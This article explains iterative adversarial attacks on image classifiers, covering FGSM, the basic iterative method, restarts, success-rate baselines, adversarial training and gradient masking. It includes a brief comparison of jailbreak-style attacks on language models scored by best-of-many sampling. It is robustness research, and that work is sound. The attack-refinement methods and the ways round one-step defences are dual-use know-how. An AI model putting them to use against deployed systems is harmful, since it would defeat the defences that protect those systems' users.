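# Iterative adversarial examples from images to text: does refining a failed attack raise its success rate?

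## What counts as a failed attack, and what repeating it can mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within set limits, so that a machine-learning model errs on it. The best-known cases are photographs. For example, an attacker changes each pixel too slightly for a person to notice, and a classifier that had recognised a pig now labels the picture an airliner. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology issued by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace such inputs to work on spam filters in 2004. They credit two groups, working independently in 2013, with an effective way of producing them for neural networks. Researchers have since also attacked models of text, speech and video.

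Attacks often fail at the first attempt. The attacker can then refine the failed input, start over, repeat the attempt, or allow a larger change. People call all of these "iteration", but only the first uses what the failure produced. We need fixed terms to ask whether refinement raises the success rate, and by more than plain repetition would.

### Limits, scores and access

For images, the perturbation limit, written ε, is usually the most the attacker may change any one pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 lets the attacker brighten or darken each pixel by at most 8. If x is the original image, y is its correct label and δ is the change, the attacker wants a δ with no entry larger than ε in size that makes the model give x + δ a label other than y.

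Text has no such measure, because a word cannot be changed by a small amount. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes the constraints that attackers use instead, such as requiring the altered text to keep its meaning or not to look suspicious to a human reader.

The loss measures how badly the model does on an input. For a classifier, it is typically the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so it is 0.08 at a probability of 92% and 0.60 at 55%. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the input. To choose the adjustment, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss, which has one entry per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value increases.

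Computing a gradient directly requires the model's weights. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and the rest of the system's details. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which may be labels alone or may include the model's confidence. The query budget is the number of queries the attacker may make. A black-box attacker can also build the example on another model and rely on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. Some attackers have intermediate access, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights.

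*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) distinguishes the candidate images an attack produces from those the model actually misclassifies, and it focuses mainly on misclassified candidates whose clean versions the model classified correctly. The attack success rate likewise includes only inputs the model classified correctly before the attack, and measures the share of them it misclassifies afterwards. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, the guide to an open-source library for attacking text models, gives an example with 200 film reviews. The model misclassified 43 of them before the attack, which left 157 to attack. The attack succeeded on 128, a success rate of 81.5%, and failed on 29. Dividing by all 200 reviews would have given 64%.

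### What a failure leaves behind

A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists within the limit. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that checking every permitted change to an image is in general computationally intractable. The share of inputs on which a model withstands a given attack is therefore only an upper bound on the share on which it would withstand the best possible attack.

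A failed candidate usually has a score, though. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "pug" with 92% confidence, and a first attack lowers that to 55%, with "bulldog" at 40%. The attack has failed because the label has not changed, but the loss has risen from 0.08 to 0.60, and the image looks closer to an error than the original did. Refinement means continuing from such a candidate, usually the one with the best score so far. This helps only if candidates on which the model is less confident tend to be closer to ones it misclassifies. An attacker who sees only labels has much less information, since the model returns "pug" both for a candidate that is close to being misclassified and for one that is far from it.

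*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) identifies six ways gradient-based attacks fail, few of which can be fixed by running more steps. Some part of the model may have no usable gradient. The model may behave randomly, so that following the gradient does not move the loss the right way. The attack may reach a flat region where it finds no adversarial example, or the attacker may have worked on a stand-in model that lacks the real one's defence. More steps do help when the attack stopped too early, as happened with two published defences whose designers had tested them with only 7 and 10 steps.

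The remaining type of failure is a bug. In the four most-used software libraries, a standard many-step attack returned the last candidate on its path even when an earlier one had fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues propose keeping the best candidate found anywhere on the path, and repeating the attack only on the inputs that a given failure affected. Part of the measured gain from a second round may therefore come from repairing a faulty first round.

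The score an attack on text uses to rank possible word changes does not have to be perfect. The attack can compute it by running the model on each change, which is exact but slow, or estimate it from a gradient. The estimate assumes that the loss is nearly linear around the input and that the rest of the text stays fixed while the attack evaluates one change. Roth and colleagues think that neither assumption probably holds in most cases, but that the search can usually find an adversarial example anyway.

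### Four things called iteration

Suppose the limit for the pug photograph is ε = 8, and the failed first attempt was a single step of the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computed one gradient and moved every pixel by 8 in the direction that raises the loss.

To refine the attack, the attacker computes a new gradient at the failed image, changes each pixel value by 1 or 2 in the direction the gradient indicates, and brings any pixel that differs from the original photograph by more than 8 back to that limit. After a few such steps, the probability of "pug" might be 38% and that of "bulldog" 55%, so the attack has succeeded within the original limit. The basic iterative method uses the same kind of step, but its steps are small from the start.

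A restart discards the 55% image and runs the whole attack again from the original photograph or a random point near it. This one-step attack has no randomness, so restarting it from the original photograph would return the same failed image. Starting from a random point may produce a different one. A restart can still use some information from earlier runs. For example, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) draws its new starting point at a distance from the original that depends on the smallest successful change found so far.

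An attacker can resample only if the first attempt involved randomness. Suppose the attacker had added a random pattern of +8 and −8 to the pixels instead of following a gradient. To resample, the attacker would keep drawing new patterns, regardless of how the earlier ones scored. Restarting an attack from independent random points is statistically the same, except that the attacker repeats a whole run instead of a single draw.

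The last kind is a second round with looser limits. The attacker raises ε to 16, takes the same single step and gets "bulldog". The right comparison is a first attempt at ε = 16, which would have produced the identical image, so the success is not evidence that building on the failed attack helped.

Refinement and restarting can give quite different results on the same budget. Doldo and colleagues examined projected gradient descent, a many-step refining attack, with a fixed step size. If this attack returns to an image it has already visited, it repeats the same sequence of images forever, so further steps cannot succeed and the attacker has to jump elsewhere. In their tests on seven models trained to resist attack, with 500 steps per image, random restarts after each such cycle helped little, lowering the share of images on which the models withstood the attack by at most about a third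 of a percentage point. By contrast, *Pixle* (2022) describes a black-box attack that rearranges pixels, for which up to 50 restarts of 100 iterations each beat a single run of up to 10,000 iterations. Neither strategy is better in general, and reporting only "more iterations" leaves it unclear which one was used.

### The baseline that refinement has to beat

Repetition raises the success rate even when the attacker learns nothing. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself once per attempt, so the chance of at least one success in T attempts is

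1 − (1 − p)^T.

If an attack succeeds with probability p = 0.2 on each try, then T = 10 blind tries will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A refining attack that takes ten rounds to go from 20% to 80% does worse than blind repetition.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts give at least one success 98% of the time. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two attacks on a language model. One attack, with a reported success rate of 89%, was scored on the best of 392 sampled outputs per request. The other, at 31%, was scored on a single output. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that any method scored on its best of many tries should have to beat repeated sampling.

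The formula holds for one input with one p. Inputs differ in difficulty, so putting an average p into the formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose half the inputs have p = 0.4 and the other half have p = 0. The average is still 0.2, but ten attempts succeed on 99.4% of the first half and none of the second. That is about 50% overall, while the formula gives 89% for p = 0.2. The table shows both cases per 100 inputs, with resampling only.

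| Round | Every input at p = 0.2: successes so far | Share of remaining inputs that fall in this round | Half at 0.4, half at 0: successes so far | Share of remaining inputs that fall in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20% | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 36 | 20% | 32 | 15% |
| 3 | 49 | 20% | 39 | 11% |
| 5 | 67 | 20% | 46 | 5% |
| 10 | 89 | 20% | 50 | 0.4% |

The two cases are indistinguishable after one round. In the mixed case, almost four-fifths of all successes come in the first three rounds, and the curve is then nearly flat. It flattens because the easy inputs have left the pool, while the attack and the difficulty of each input stay the same from round 1 to round 10.

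Medical statisticians call this effect frailty. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* gives an example with two hidden groups of patients, one with a constant risk of death of 0.5 and the other with a constant risk of 0.1. An observer who cannot tell the groups apart sees only the combined survival curve, on which the risk starts at 0.3 and falls towards 0.1 as the frailer patients die.

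Real data on repeated attempts show the same pattern. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied language models' repeated independent attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems, and repeated independent attacks on each of 159 test prompts. For any single problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially as attempts increased, as the formula requires. The average failure rate across all of them mostly fell far more slowly, because a small fraction of very hard cases accounted for most of the remaining failures. The spread of success rates across prompts can also change while the average stays the same. When Chouldechova and colleagues made a language model's outputs more variable, the success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% over most settings, but the chance of at least one success in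 49 attempts rose because more prompts had moved from practically no chance of success to a small one.

A success curve that flattens after a few rounds does not show that refinement has stopped working. Doldo and colleagues found that on twelve models trained to resist attack, successful attacks typically needed only 2 or 3 of the 1,000 steps allowed. Later steps may be weak, or hardly any attack within the limit could have succeeded on the remaining images. Success counts per round can't distinguish between these explanations.

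### The success rate on survivors

The overall success rate combines successes from the first round with those from later rounds. The success rate on survivors, the inputs on which the first round failed, shows more clearly what the later rounds add. It is the share of those inputs on which later rounds succeed under the same limit. In TextAttack's example, the survivors are the 29 reviews on which the attack failed. If a second round succeeded on 10 of them, the rate on survivors would be 34%, while the overall rate would rise only from 81.5% to 87.9%.

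This quantity needs its own baseline, which can't be calculated from the first round's average p alone. Of the 100 inputs in the table, 80 survive round 1. If every input has p = 0.2, nine more independent attempts succeed on 87% of the survivors. In the mixed case, the attack can never succeed on 50 of the survivors but can on the other 30, so nine more independent attempts succeed on 37%. A refining attack that succeeded on 45% of the survivors in nine rounds would be much worse than independent repetition in the first case and better in the mixed case. Finding out which case applies requires running the resampling on those same survivors, with the same limit and query budget.

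## From one gradient step to many: the first ImageNet experiments

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) dates from 2014, and researchers began repeating it in small steps in 2016. The classifiers they attacked had no defence. Most of the tests below used Inception v3, a Google network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large public image collection. Attacks and classifiers have changed a great deal since, but these early experiments are still useful for studying refinement because the attacks contain no randomness, so blind repetition cannot explain any gain.

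### Deriving the one-step attack

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) began with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes the pixels with weights w₁, w₂, … by δ₁, δ₂, …, the total changes by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + ⋯. When each δ must lie between −ε and ε, the total rises most if the attacker adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one. With n pixels and weights whose average absolute value is m, the total rises by εmn.

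This number grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes by more than ε. Suppose there are 10,000 pixels, every weight has size 0.01, and ε = 1. The best change raises the total by 100. A random pattern of +1 and −1 typically moves it by about 1, up or down, because most of the effects cancel. Even the best of a million random patterns would raise it by only about 5. Resampling random noise is therefore a very weak attack on this kind of model.

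The loss of a neural network is not linear, but close to the original image x a linear formula approximates it:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here J is the loss and g₁ to gₙ are the entries of its gradient at x. The gradient now plays the part of the weights, so the best change under the approximation is ε times the sign of each entry. This gives the FGSM formula:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

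∇J(x, y) is the full gradient for the image x with correct label y. The sign function turns each positive entry into +1 and each negative entry into −1, and leaves zeros unchanged, so a pixel with a tiny nonzero gradient moves as far as a pixel with a large one.

If the loss were linear over the whole permitted range, one full step would already be the best permitted change, and refining it within the same limit could not raise the loss further. The same is true if the loss always rises with a linear score, as it does in logistic regression, a simple two-class model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That ε is about 64 on the 0–255 scale, but people can still read the digits because the images are almost pure black and white.

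Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are also close to linear, because their designers build them that way to make them easier to train. At the same limit, FGSM made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. Another misclassified 87.15% of small colour photographs at ε = 0.1, with pixel values scaled differently. Such high rates from a crude method support the argument. The attack failed on the remaining tenth or so of the images either because no permitted change would have worked or because the loss curved and the single step went wrong.

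### A step that goes too far

An image with only two pixels is enough to show how a single step can go wrong. Suppose there are two possible labels and ε = 8. The model errs once its probability for the correct label drops below 50%, which happens when the loss exceeds 0.69. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, and suppose that for changes between 0 and 8 the loss is

J = 0.30 + 0.05a + 0.05b − 0.01b²

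The gradient is 0.05 for the first pixel and 0.05 − 0.02b for the second. At the original image both entries are 0.05, so FGSM moves both pixels up by 8. The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.10, at which the attack would easily succeed. The true loss is 0.46, and the model still gives the correct label a probability of 63%. Raising the second pixel increases the loss only until b = 2.5, and at b = 8 the loss is lower than if the attacker had left that pixel alone.

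The iterative attack changes each pixel by 1 at a time, recomputes the gradient after each step, and clips any total change beyond 8.

| Step | Change to the two pixels (a, b) | Loss | Probability of the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0.30 | 74% |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.39 | 68% |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 0.46 | 63% |
| 3 | 3, 3 | 0.51 | 60% |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 0.56 | 57% |
| 5 | 5, 3 | 0.61 | 54% |
| 6 | 6, 2 | 0.66 | 52% |
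| 7 | 7, 3 | 0.71 | 49% |
| 8 | 8, 2 | 0.76 | 47% |
| 9 | 8, 3 | 0.76 | 47% |

After step 3, the gradient for the second pixel changes sign, and that pixel moves back and forth between 2 and 3 while the first pixel keeps rising. The attack succeeds at step 7, and at step 9 clipping holds the first pixel at 8.

A shorter single step would not have solved the problem. FGSM always moves both pixels by the same amount here, and along that line the loss peaks at 0.55, when both have moved by 5. To raise the loss further, the attacker has to change direction, which requires computing a new gradient.

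Starting from the failed FGSM image also works. At a = 8 and b = 8, the new gradient is 0.05 for the first pixel and −0.11 for the second. The first pixel stays at its limit while the second moves back to 7, 6 and then 5. The loss rises to 0.56, 0.64 and then 0.70, so three refining steps make the failed attack succeed without increasing ε.

### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced this procedure as the basic iterative method (BIM). Their main interest was whether adversarial images still work after someone prints and photographs them, but they first compared the attacks on the digital images. BIM starts from the original image, x₀ = x, and repeats

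xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ, y)) )

The step size is α. After each step, Clip keeps each pixel between 0 and 255 and within ε of its value in the original image x, so the permitted change does not grow with the number of steps.

Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1, the smallest possible change in a stored pixel value. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8, 20 at ε = 16 and 52 at ε = 48. They chose this rule by judgement, so that a pixel could move from its original value to the limit with a few steps to spare while the computation stayed manageable.

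They also introduced a variant with a different aim. ImageNet has many similar categories, and an attack that only pushes the image away from the correct label can end in a dull mistake, such as one breed of sled dog for another. The variant looks up the label to which the model gives the lowest probability on the original image, and then moves towards it:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ − α · sign(∇J(xₖ, y_LL)) )

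Here y_LL is the least likely label. For an image of a dog, it might be "aeroplane". The minus sign is needed because the attacker now wants to reduce the loss for that label. In the accuracy figures below, any wrong label counts as an error, even if it isn't the target.

This family of attacks is still in use. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) lists FGSM, BIM and projected gradient descent (PGD) as the common benchmark attacks on classifiers. PGD differs from BIM mainly in its random starting point, and according to *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026), people often treat the two as identical. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes BIM and PGD as more effective than single-step attacks. The first ImageNet experiments also found an advantage for iterative attacks, but its size varied widely.

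### One step and many on 50,000 photographs

Kurakin and colleagues ran the attacks on all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, with limits from ε = 2 to ε = 128. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is the model's first choice, and top-5 accuracy, the share whose correct label is among its first five.

FGSM cut top-1 accuracy by half and top-5 accuracy by about 40% even at the smallest values of ε. Raising ε to 32 made little further difference. Beyond that, accuracy fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128, where the noise also made the images unrecognisable to people. BIM produced better adversarial images below ε = 48 but did not improve after that. The least-likely-class method caused errors on most images even at fairly small values of ε. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at 16 or below in their later experiments, where people see the change as slight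 noise if they see it at all.

The long flat stretch for FGSM suggests that the loss is curved. If the loss were linear, a limit of 32 would raise it sixteen times as much as a limit of 2, and many more images would be misclassified.

The second 2016 paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, is mostly about training networks to resist attacks, but it also gives exact figures for Inception v3 with ordinary training. The table shows top-1 accuracy after each attack. Accuracy without an attack was about 78%, except for the network in the FGSM row, which was trained for less time and had 76.8%.

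| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| BIM, many steps | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Least likely class, one step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Least likely class, many steps | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Under the same perturbation limit of ε = 16, the attack targeting the least likely class reduced accuracy to 0.7% with twenty small steps and to 29.5% with one full step. The attack success rates were roughly 99% and 62%, respectively.

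These figures also give a minimum for the many-step attack's success rate on images that survived the one-step attack. The model still classified 29.5% of images correctly after one step. At most 0.7 percentage points of that 29.5% can have withstood the many-step attack, so it succeeded on at least 98% of these images. The same calculation gives at least 24% at ε = 2, 80% at ε = 4 and 93% at ε = 8. It assumes that the one-step and many-step rows describe the same network. Their accuracies without an attack differ by only 0.1 points, so any resulting error should be small.

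With the permitted change limited to ε = 2, the many-step attack cut accuracy to 23.3% in two or three steps. The one-step attack never got accuracy below 27.2% in the table, even with four or eight times that limit. Raising the limit helped a lot only when the attacker also recomputed the gradient.

In the 2016 figures, the effect of extra steps cannot be separated from the effect of a larger ε, because the number of steps depends on ε. Going from ε = 4 to ε = 16 also means going from 5 steps to 20. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, later recommended plotting success against ε and against the number of steps as two separate curves.

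### Why BIM seemed to stall

BIM gained much less from its extra steps. At ε = 16, it reduced accuracy to 25.9%, compared with 36.7% for FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues found the same ranking in a smaller test with 1,000 images per attack on four undefended networks. At ε = 16, the networks misclassified 62–70% of the FGSM images, 73–79% of the BIM images and 99–100% of the images from the many-step attack targeting the least likely class.

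After BIM at ε = 16, top-5 accuracy was 28.8%, only 2.9 points above top-1 accuracy. After a single step towards the least likely class, top-5 accuracy was 57.2%, almost 28 points above top-1. So BIM usually either pushed the correct label out of the top five or left it in first place. If the attack had just stopped too early, more images would probably have had the correct label in second or third place. BIM seems to have made no progress on the images that were still classified correctly, in which case more of the same steps would not have helped much.

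Later tests did not reproduce this plateau. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attacked four undefended networks at ε = 16, using 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly. They compared FGSM with an iterative version that takes ten steps of 1.6, which add up to 16 and so stay within the limit even without clipping. The last column of the table gives the ten-step attack's minimum success rate on images that survived FGSM, calculated by assuming that FGSM also missed every image the ten-step attack missed.

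| Network | FGSM | Ten steps | Minimum on FGSM's survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 61.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55.3% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 72.9% | 98.6% | 94.8% |

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) also reports a 100% success rate for iterative FGSM on Inception v3. The 2016 accuracy figures for BIM imply a success rate of only about 67% on the same type of network, with the same perturbation limit and twice as many steps.

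The cause of this difference is unclear. The tests used different images, but choosing images that several networks all classify correctly should, if anything, make the attack harder. Differences in the trained copies of the network or in the attack code may explain it. The code is a plausible cause because *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks and found problems that kept many of them from finding better solutions or from running at all. Whatever the reason, the plateau should not count as evidence that the success rate of many-step attacks has a natural limit on undefended classifiers.

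Dong and colleagues also varied ε from 1 to 40 on Inception v3, with steps of size 1. The iterative attack soon reached 100% success, while FGSM became less successful at the larger limits. They attributed FGSM's decline to its assumption of linearity, which is also the problem in the two-pixel example. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found evidence more favourable to one large step. As they moved a single handwritten digit along the FGSM direction, the label scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε. These findings can both be right, because the linear approximation may work well for a small network on digits and fail over a similar distance for a deep network on photographs.

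The ten-step result is strong evidence for refinement in two respects. Both attacks had the same perturbation limit, and repeating FGSM unchanged on the images it had failed to fool would have gained nothing. However, the ten-step attack used ten gradients to FGSM's one. A stricter comparison would also give the one-step attack ten random starting points, which Dong and colleagues did not do.

### Continuing from the images that survived

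BIM starts from the original photograph and refines its own intermediate images, rather than continuing from an image on which a full FGSM step has failed. Wu, Sang and colleagues (2018), in *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation*, came closer to the latter by applying full steps in several rounds and recording the results. They took the 38,245 validation images that an undefended Inception v3 classified correctly and moved each one towards its least likely class. The network still labelled two of their example photographs "dog" after the first round but misclassified them after the second.

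| Round | Misclassified | Still correct | Minimum success on the previous round's survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.1% | 25.9% | – |
| 2 | 96.8% | 3.2% | 88% |
| 3 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 41% |

About 9,900 images were still classified correctly after the first round, 1,200 after the second and 730 after the third. The last column is again calculated from the overall rates. It is a minimum because an image misclassified in one round could in principle return to its correct label in the next.

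The paper's round-by-round table gives a failure rate of 17.2% for round 1, but the 74.1% success rate implies 25.9%, which is the figure in an earlier table. The 17.2% also appears there as the failure rate for a subset of 5,857 images, so it is probably a copying error. Even if it were right, the second round would have succeeded on at least 81% of the images that survived the first.

The success rate rose from 74% in the first round to at least 88% in the second, on images that had proved harder than average. Independent repetition could not have produced this rise, because its success rate on the remaining inputs stays level or falls with each round. The second round must have benefited from either the information in the failed images or more room to change them.

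Wu and colleagues noted that there was no consensus on why iterative attacks work better, and looked for an explanation in attention maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that contribute most to the network's decision. They measured how much the attacked image's map overlapped with the original's, where 1 is a perfect match. For successful attacks, the overlap fell from 0.451 after one round to 0.277 after two and 0.209 after three. For failed attacks, it fell only from 0.643 to 0.605 and 0.547. On this account, each round shifts the network's attention further from the object until the label changes.

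The maps fit the successes, but this is only a correlation. A network that has changed its decision will probably rely on different regions, whatever caused the change. The averages also do not follow the same images from round to round, because the failures in round 3 are only a small fraction of those in round 1.

More importantly, the permitted change may have grown with each round. Wu and colleagues' formula for a single round subtracts ε, which they call the step size, times the sign of the gradient. The formula contains no clipping, and they give no total limit for the round-by-round test. If each round added another full step, a pixel could have moved by 2ε after two rounds and 3ε after three. This would fit their finding that the example images were very different from the originals after three rounds. They warned that further rounds defeat the purpose of an adversarial example.

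They do not give the step size for this test either. In another experiment on the same 38,245 images, they used three iterations with ε = 4 on the 0–255 scale, which limits the total change to 12. Accuracy fell to 3.8% when the attack aimed at the least likely class and to 13.6% when it aimed away from the correct label, as FGSM does. Kurakin and colleagues considered a change of 12 barely visible, so the obvious damage in the three-round pictures suggests that the round-by-round test used steps larger than 4.

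The fair comparison for the second round would be a single first step of size 2ε, which Wu and colleagues do not report. In the 2016 figures for the same type of network, doubling a single step towards the least likely class lowered accuracy by 3.6 points between ε = 2 and ε = 4, made no difference between 4 and 8, and raised accuracy by 2.3 points between 8 and 16. One longer step would therefore probably not have raised success from 74.1% to 96.8%, so the new gradient computed at the failed image very likely mattered. It remains unknown how many of the images on which the first step failed would have been attacked successfully in the second round if every pixel had stayed within the original ε.

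## A classifier trained to resist one-step attacks

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues mainly tried to defend ImageNet classifiers through adversarial training, which is training a network on attacked images with their correct labels. Researchers had previously done this only with small images. One-step attacks hardly harmed the resulting network, but many-step attacks within the same perturbation limit still made it misclassify almost every image.

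### Mixed batches and random limits

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on small batches of 32 images. In each batch they replaced 16 images with attacked versions and left the other 16 clean. They computed the attacks afresh for every batch from the network's current weights. The loss for a batch was

(sum of losses on clean images + 0.3 × sum of losses on attacked images) / (16 + 0.3 × 16)

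An attacked image counted 0.3 times as much as a clean one, and the attacked images together made up 23% of the total weight. Earlier work on small images had replaced the whole batch with attacked images, but mixing clean and attacked images in each batch worked better on ImageNet.

The training attack was a single full step towards the least likely class. Training on any one-step gradient attack made the network more resistant to all the other one-step attacks tested. Training on random noise, in patterns of +ε and −ε, did not help. After 90,000 training steps, the network trained on noise had 32.7% accuracy against FGSM at ε = 16, compared with 36.7% for a network trained only on clean images.

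When Kurakin and colleagues kept ε fixed during training, the network became robust only to that value. Every image the attacker may produce at ε = 8 is also permitted at ε = 16, so a network that withstood all changes up to 16 would also withstand all changes up to 8. Robustness at only one value therefore suggests that the network had adapted to the particular images the attack produced. To address this, they drew ε at random for each image, between 0 and 16, from a bell-shaped distribution that favours small values, with about 72% of draws below 8.

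### Accuracy of 73.9% and 1.5%

The defence lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6%. The table gives the trained network's top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, except in the last row, which gives the many-step attack's minimum success rate on images on which the one-step attack failed. Both attacks targeted the least likely class.

| Attack on the trained network | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
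|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely class, one step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Least likely class, many steps | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| BIM, many steps | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| Minimum success on one-step survivors | 60% | 90% | 96% | 98% |

At ε = 16, adversarial training raised the network's accuracy against one step towards the least likely class from 29.5% to 73.9%, and cut the attack's success rate from roughly 62% to 5%. With twenty small steps, the success rate fell only from about 99% to 98%. BIM was even slightly more effective against the trained network, reducing its accuracy to 23.2%, compared with 25.9% for the undefended one. The defence helped noticeably against many steps only at ε = 2, where it raised accuracy against the attack aimed at the least likely class from 23.3% to 29.1%.

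The last row uses the same calculation as for the undefended network. At ε = 16, the network classified 73.9% of images correctly after the one-step attack, but at most 1.5% of all images can have withstood both attacks, so the many-step attack succeeded on at least 98% of the survivors. The 73.9% may include images that the network misclassified when clean and got right only after the one-step attack, which do not count as survivors. Even if it included as many of these as the clean accuracy allows, the minimum would still be 97%.

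This calculation assumes that both rows describe the same network, but Kurakin and colleagues measured the one-step results after about 150,000 training steps and the many-step results after 140,000. Accuracy on clean images differed by only 0.2 points between the two. The one-step result also seems stable, since another network they trained on the same attack with a lower learning rate had 72.0% accuracy at ε = 16. The minimum would drop below 95% only if the network's one-step accuracy after 140,000 steps were below 30%, which is very unlikely.

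As with the undefended network, neither a larger limit nor blind repetition can explain the gain. But the increase from 5% to 98% overstates how much refinement can add to a competent first attempt, because adversarial training had made this first attempt unusually weak.

### Reading the label from the attack

Kurakin and colleagues used the least likely class in training because another network, which they had trained on FGSM images, classified FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, 86.2% on images attacked at ε = 2 and 88.7% at ε = 8.

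They called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on that label. Because the attack takes a single step, the pattern is simple and predictable, and a network can learn during training to infer the label from it. They counted a label as leaked if the network classified an image correctly when the attack used the correct label, but misclassified it when the attack did not. They also found leaks in the handwritten-digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM images. At ε = 0.3, it leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images, too few to notice among the many errors the attack caused.

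Kurakin and colleagues advised against testing with one-step attacks that use the correct label and recommended using the network's predicted label instead. They also found that leaking disappeared with many-step attacks, presumably because those attacks produce more varied patterns.

The least-likely-class attack does not use the correct label, so leaking in this sense cannot account for the 73.9%. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) suggests a broader explanation. It found that attacked images were easier to classify than clean ones even when the attack did not use the correct label. It also compared the gradient at each clean image with the gradient at its attacked version, and found that adversarial training made the two nearly unrelated. In a network trained by the method of Kurakin and colleagues, the relation became slightly negative for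 ε between 1 and 3, so a step along the clean image's gradient could lower the loss. If this is right, the attack moves the image in the wrong direction, and the network can classify it correctly without using any label information in the pattern.

### Gradients that hide nearby errors

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) why one-step training can produce such gradients. The only attacked images in the training loss are those the one-step attack generates. A network can therefore reach a low loss either by classifying every image within the limit correctly or by making the loss curve sharply around each training image, so that the gradient there leads the attack to harmless images. The second outcome is known as gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist within the limit, but the gradient at the original image does not lead to them.

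Tramèr and colleagues tested this on the adversarially trained Inception v3 from the 2016 experiments. Across 1,000 images, a one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a many-step attack reached on an undefended Inception v3, but only 7% on the trained network. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, also fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The trained network's gradients were misleading rather than weak, since their average size was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the undefended network.

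If the problem lies close to the original image, an attacker should do better by first moving away from it in any direction. Tramèr and colleagues therefore moved every pixel up or down by 8 at random and then took one gradient step of 8, keeping the total change within ε = 16. They compared this with one gradient step of 16 and with two gradient steps of 8. All three attacks targeted the least likely class. The table gives error rates on 10,000 images, including images the networks misclassified without any attack.

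| Attack at ε = 16 | Undefended Inception v3 | Trained Inception v3 | Trained Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full test set) | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| Random step, then gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 41.6% |

On the trained Inception v3, the random step raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. It also beat the attack that used two gradients, so following the first gradient was less effective than moving in a random direction. The problem was milder on the other trained network, where two gradients worked better than a random step and one gradient.

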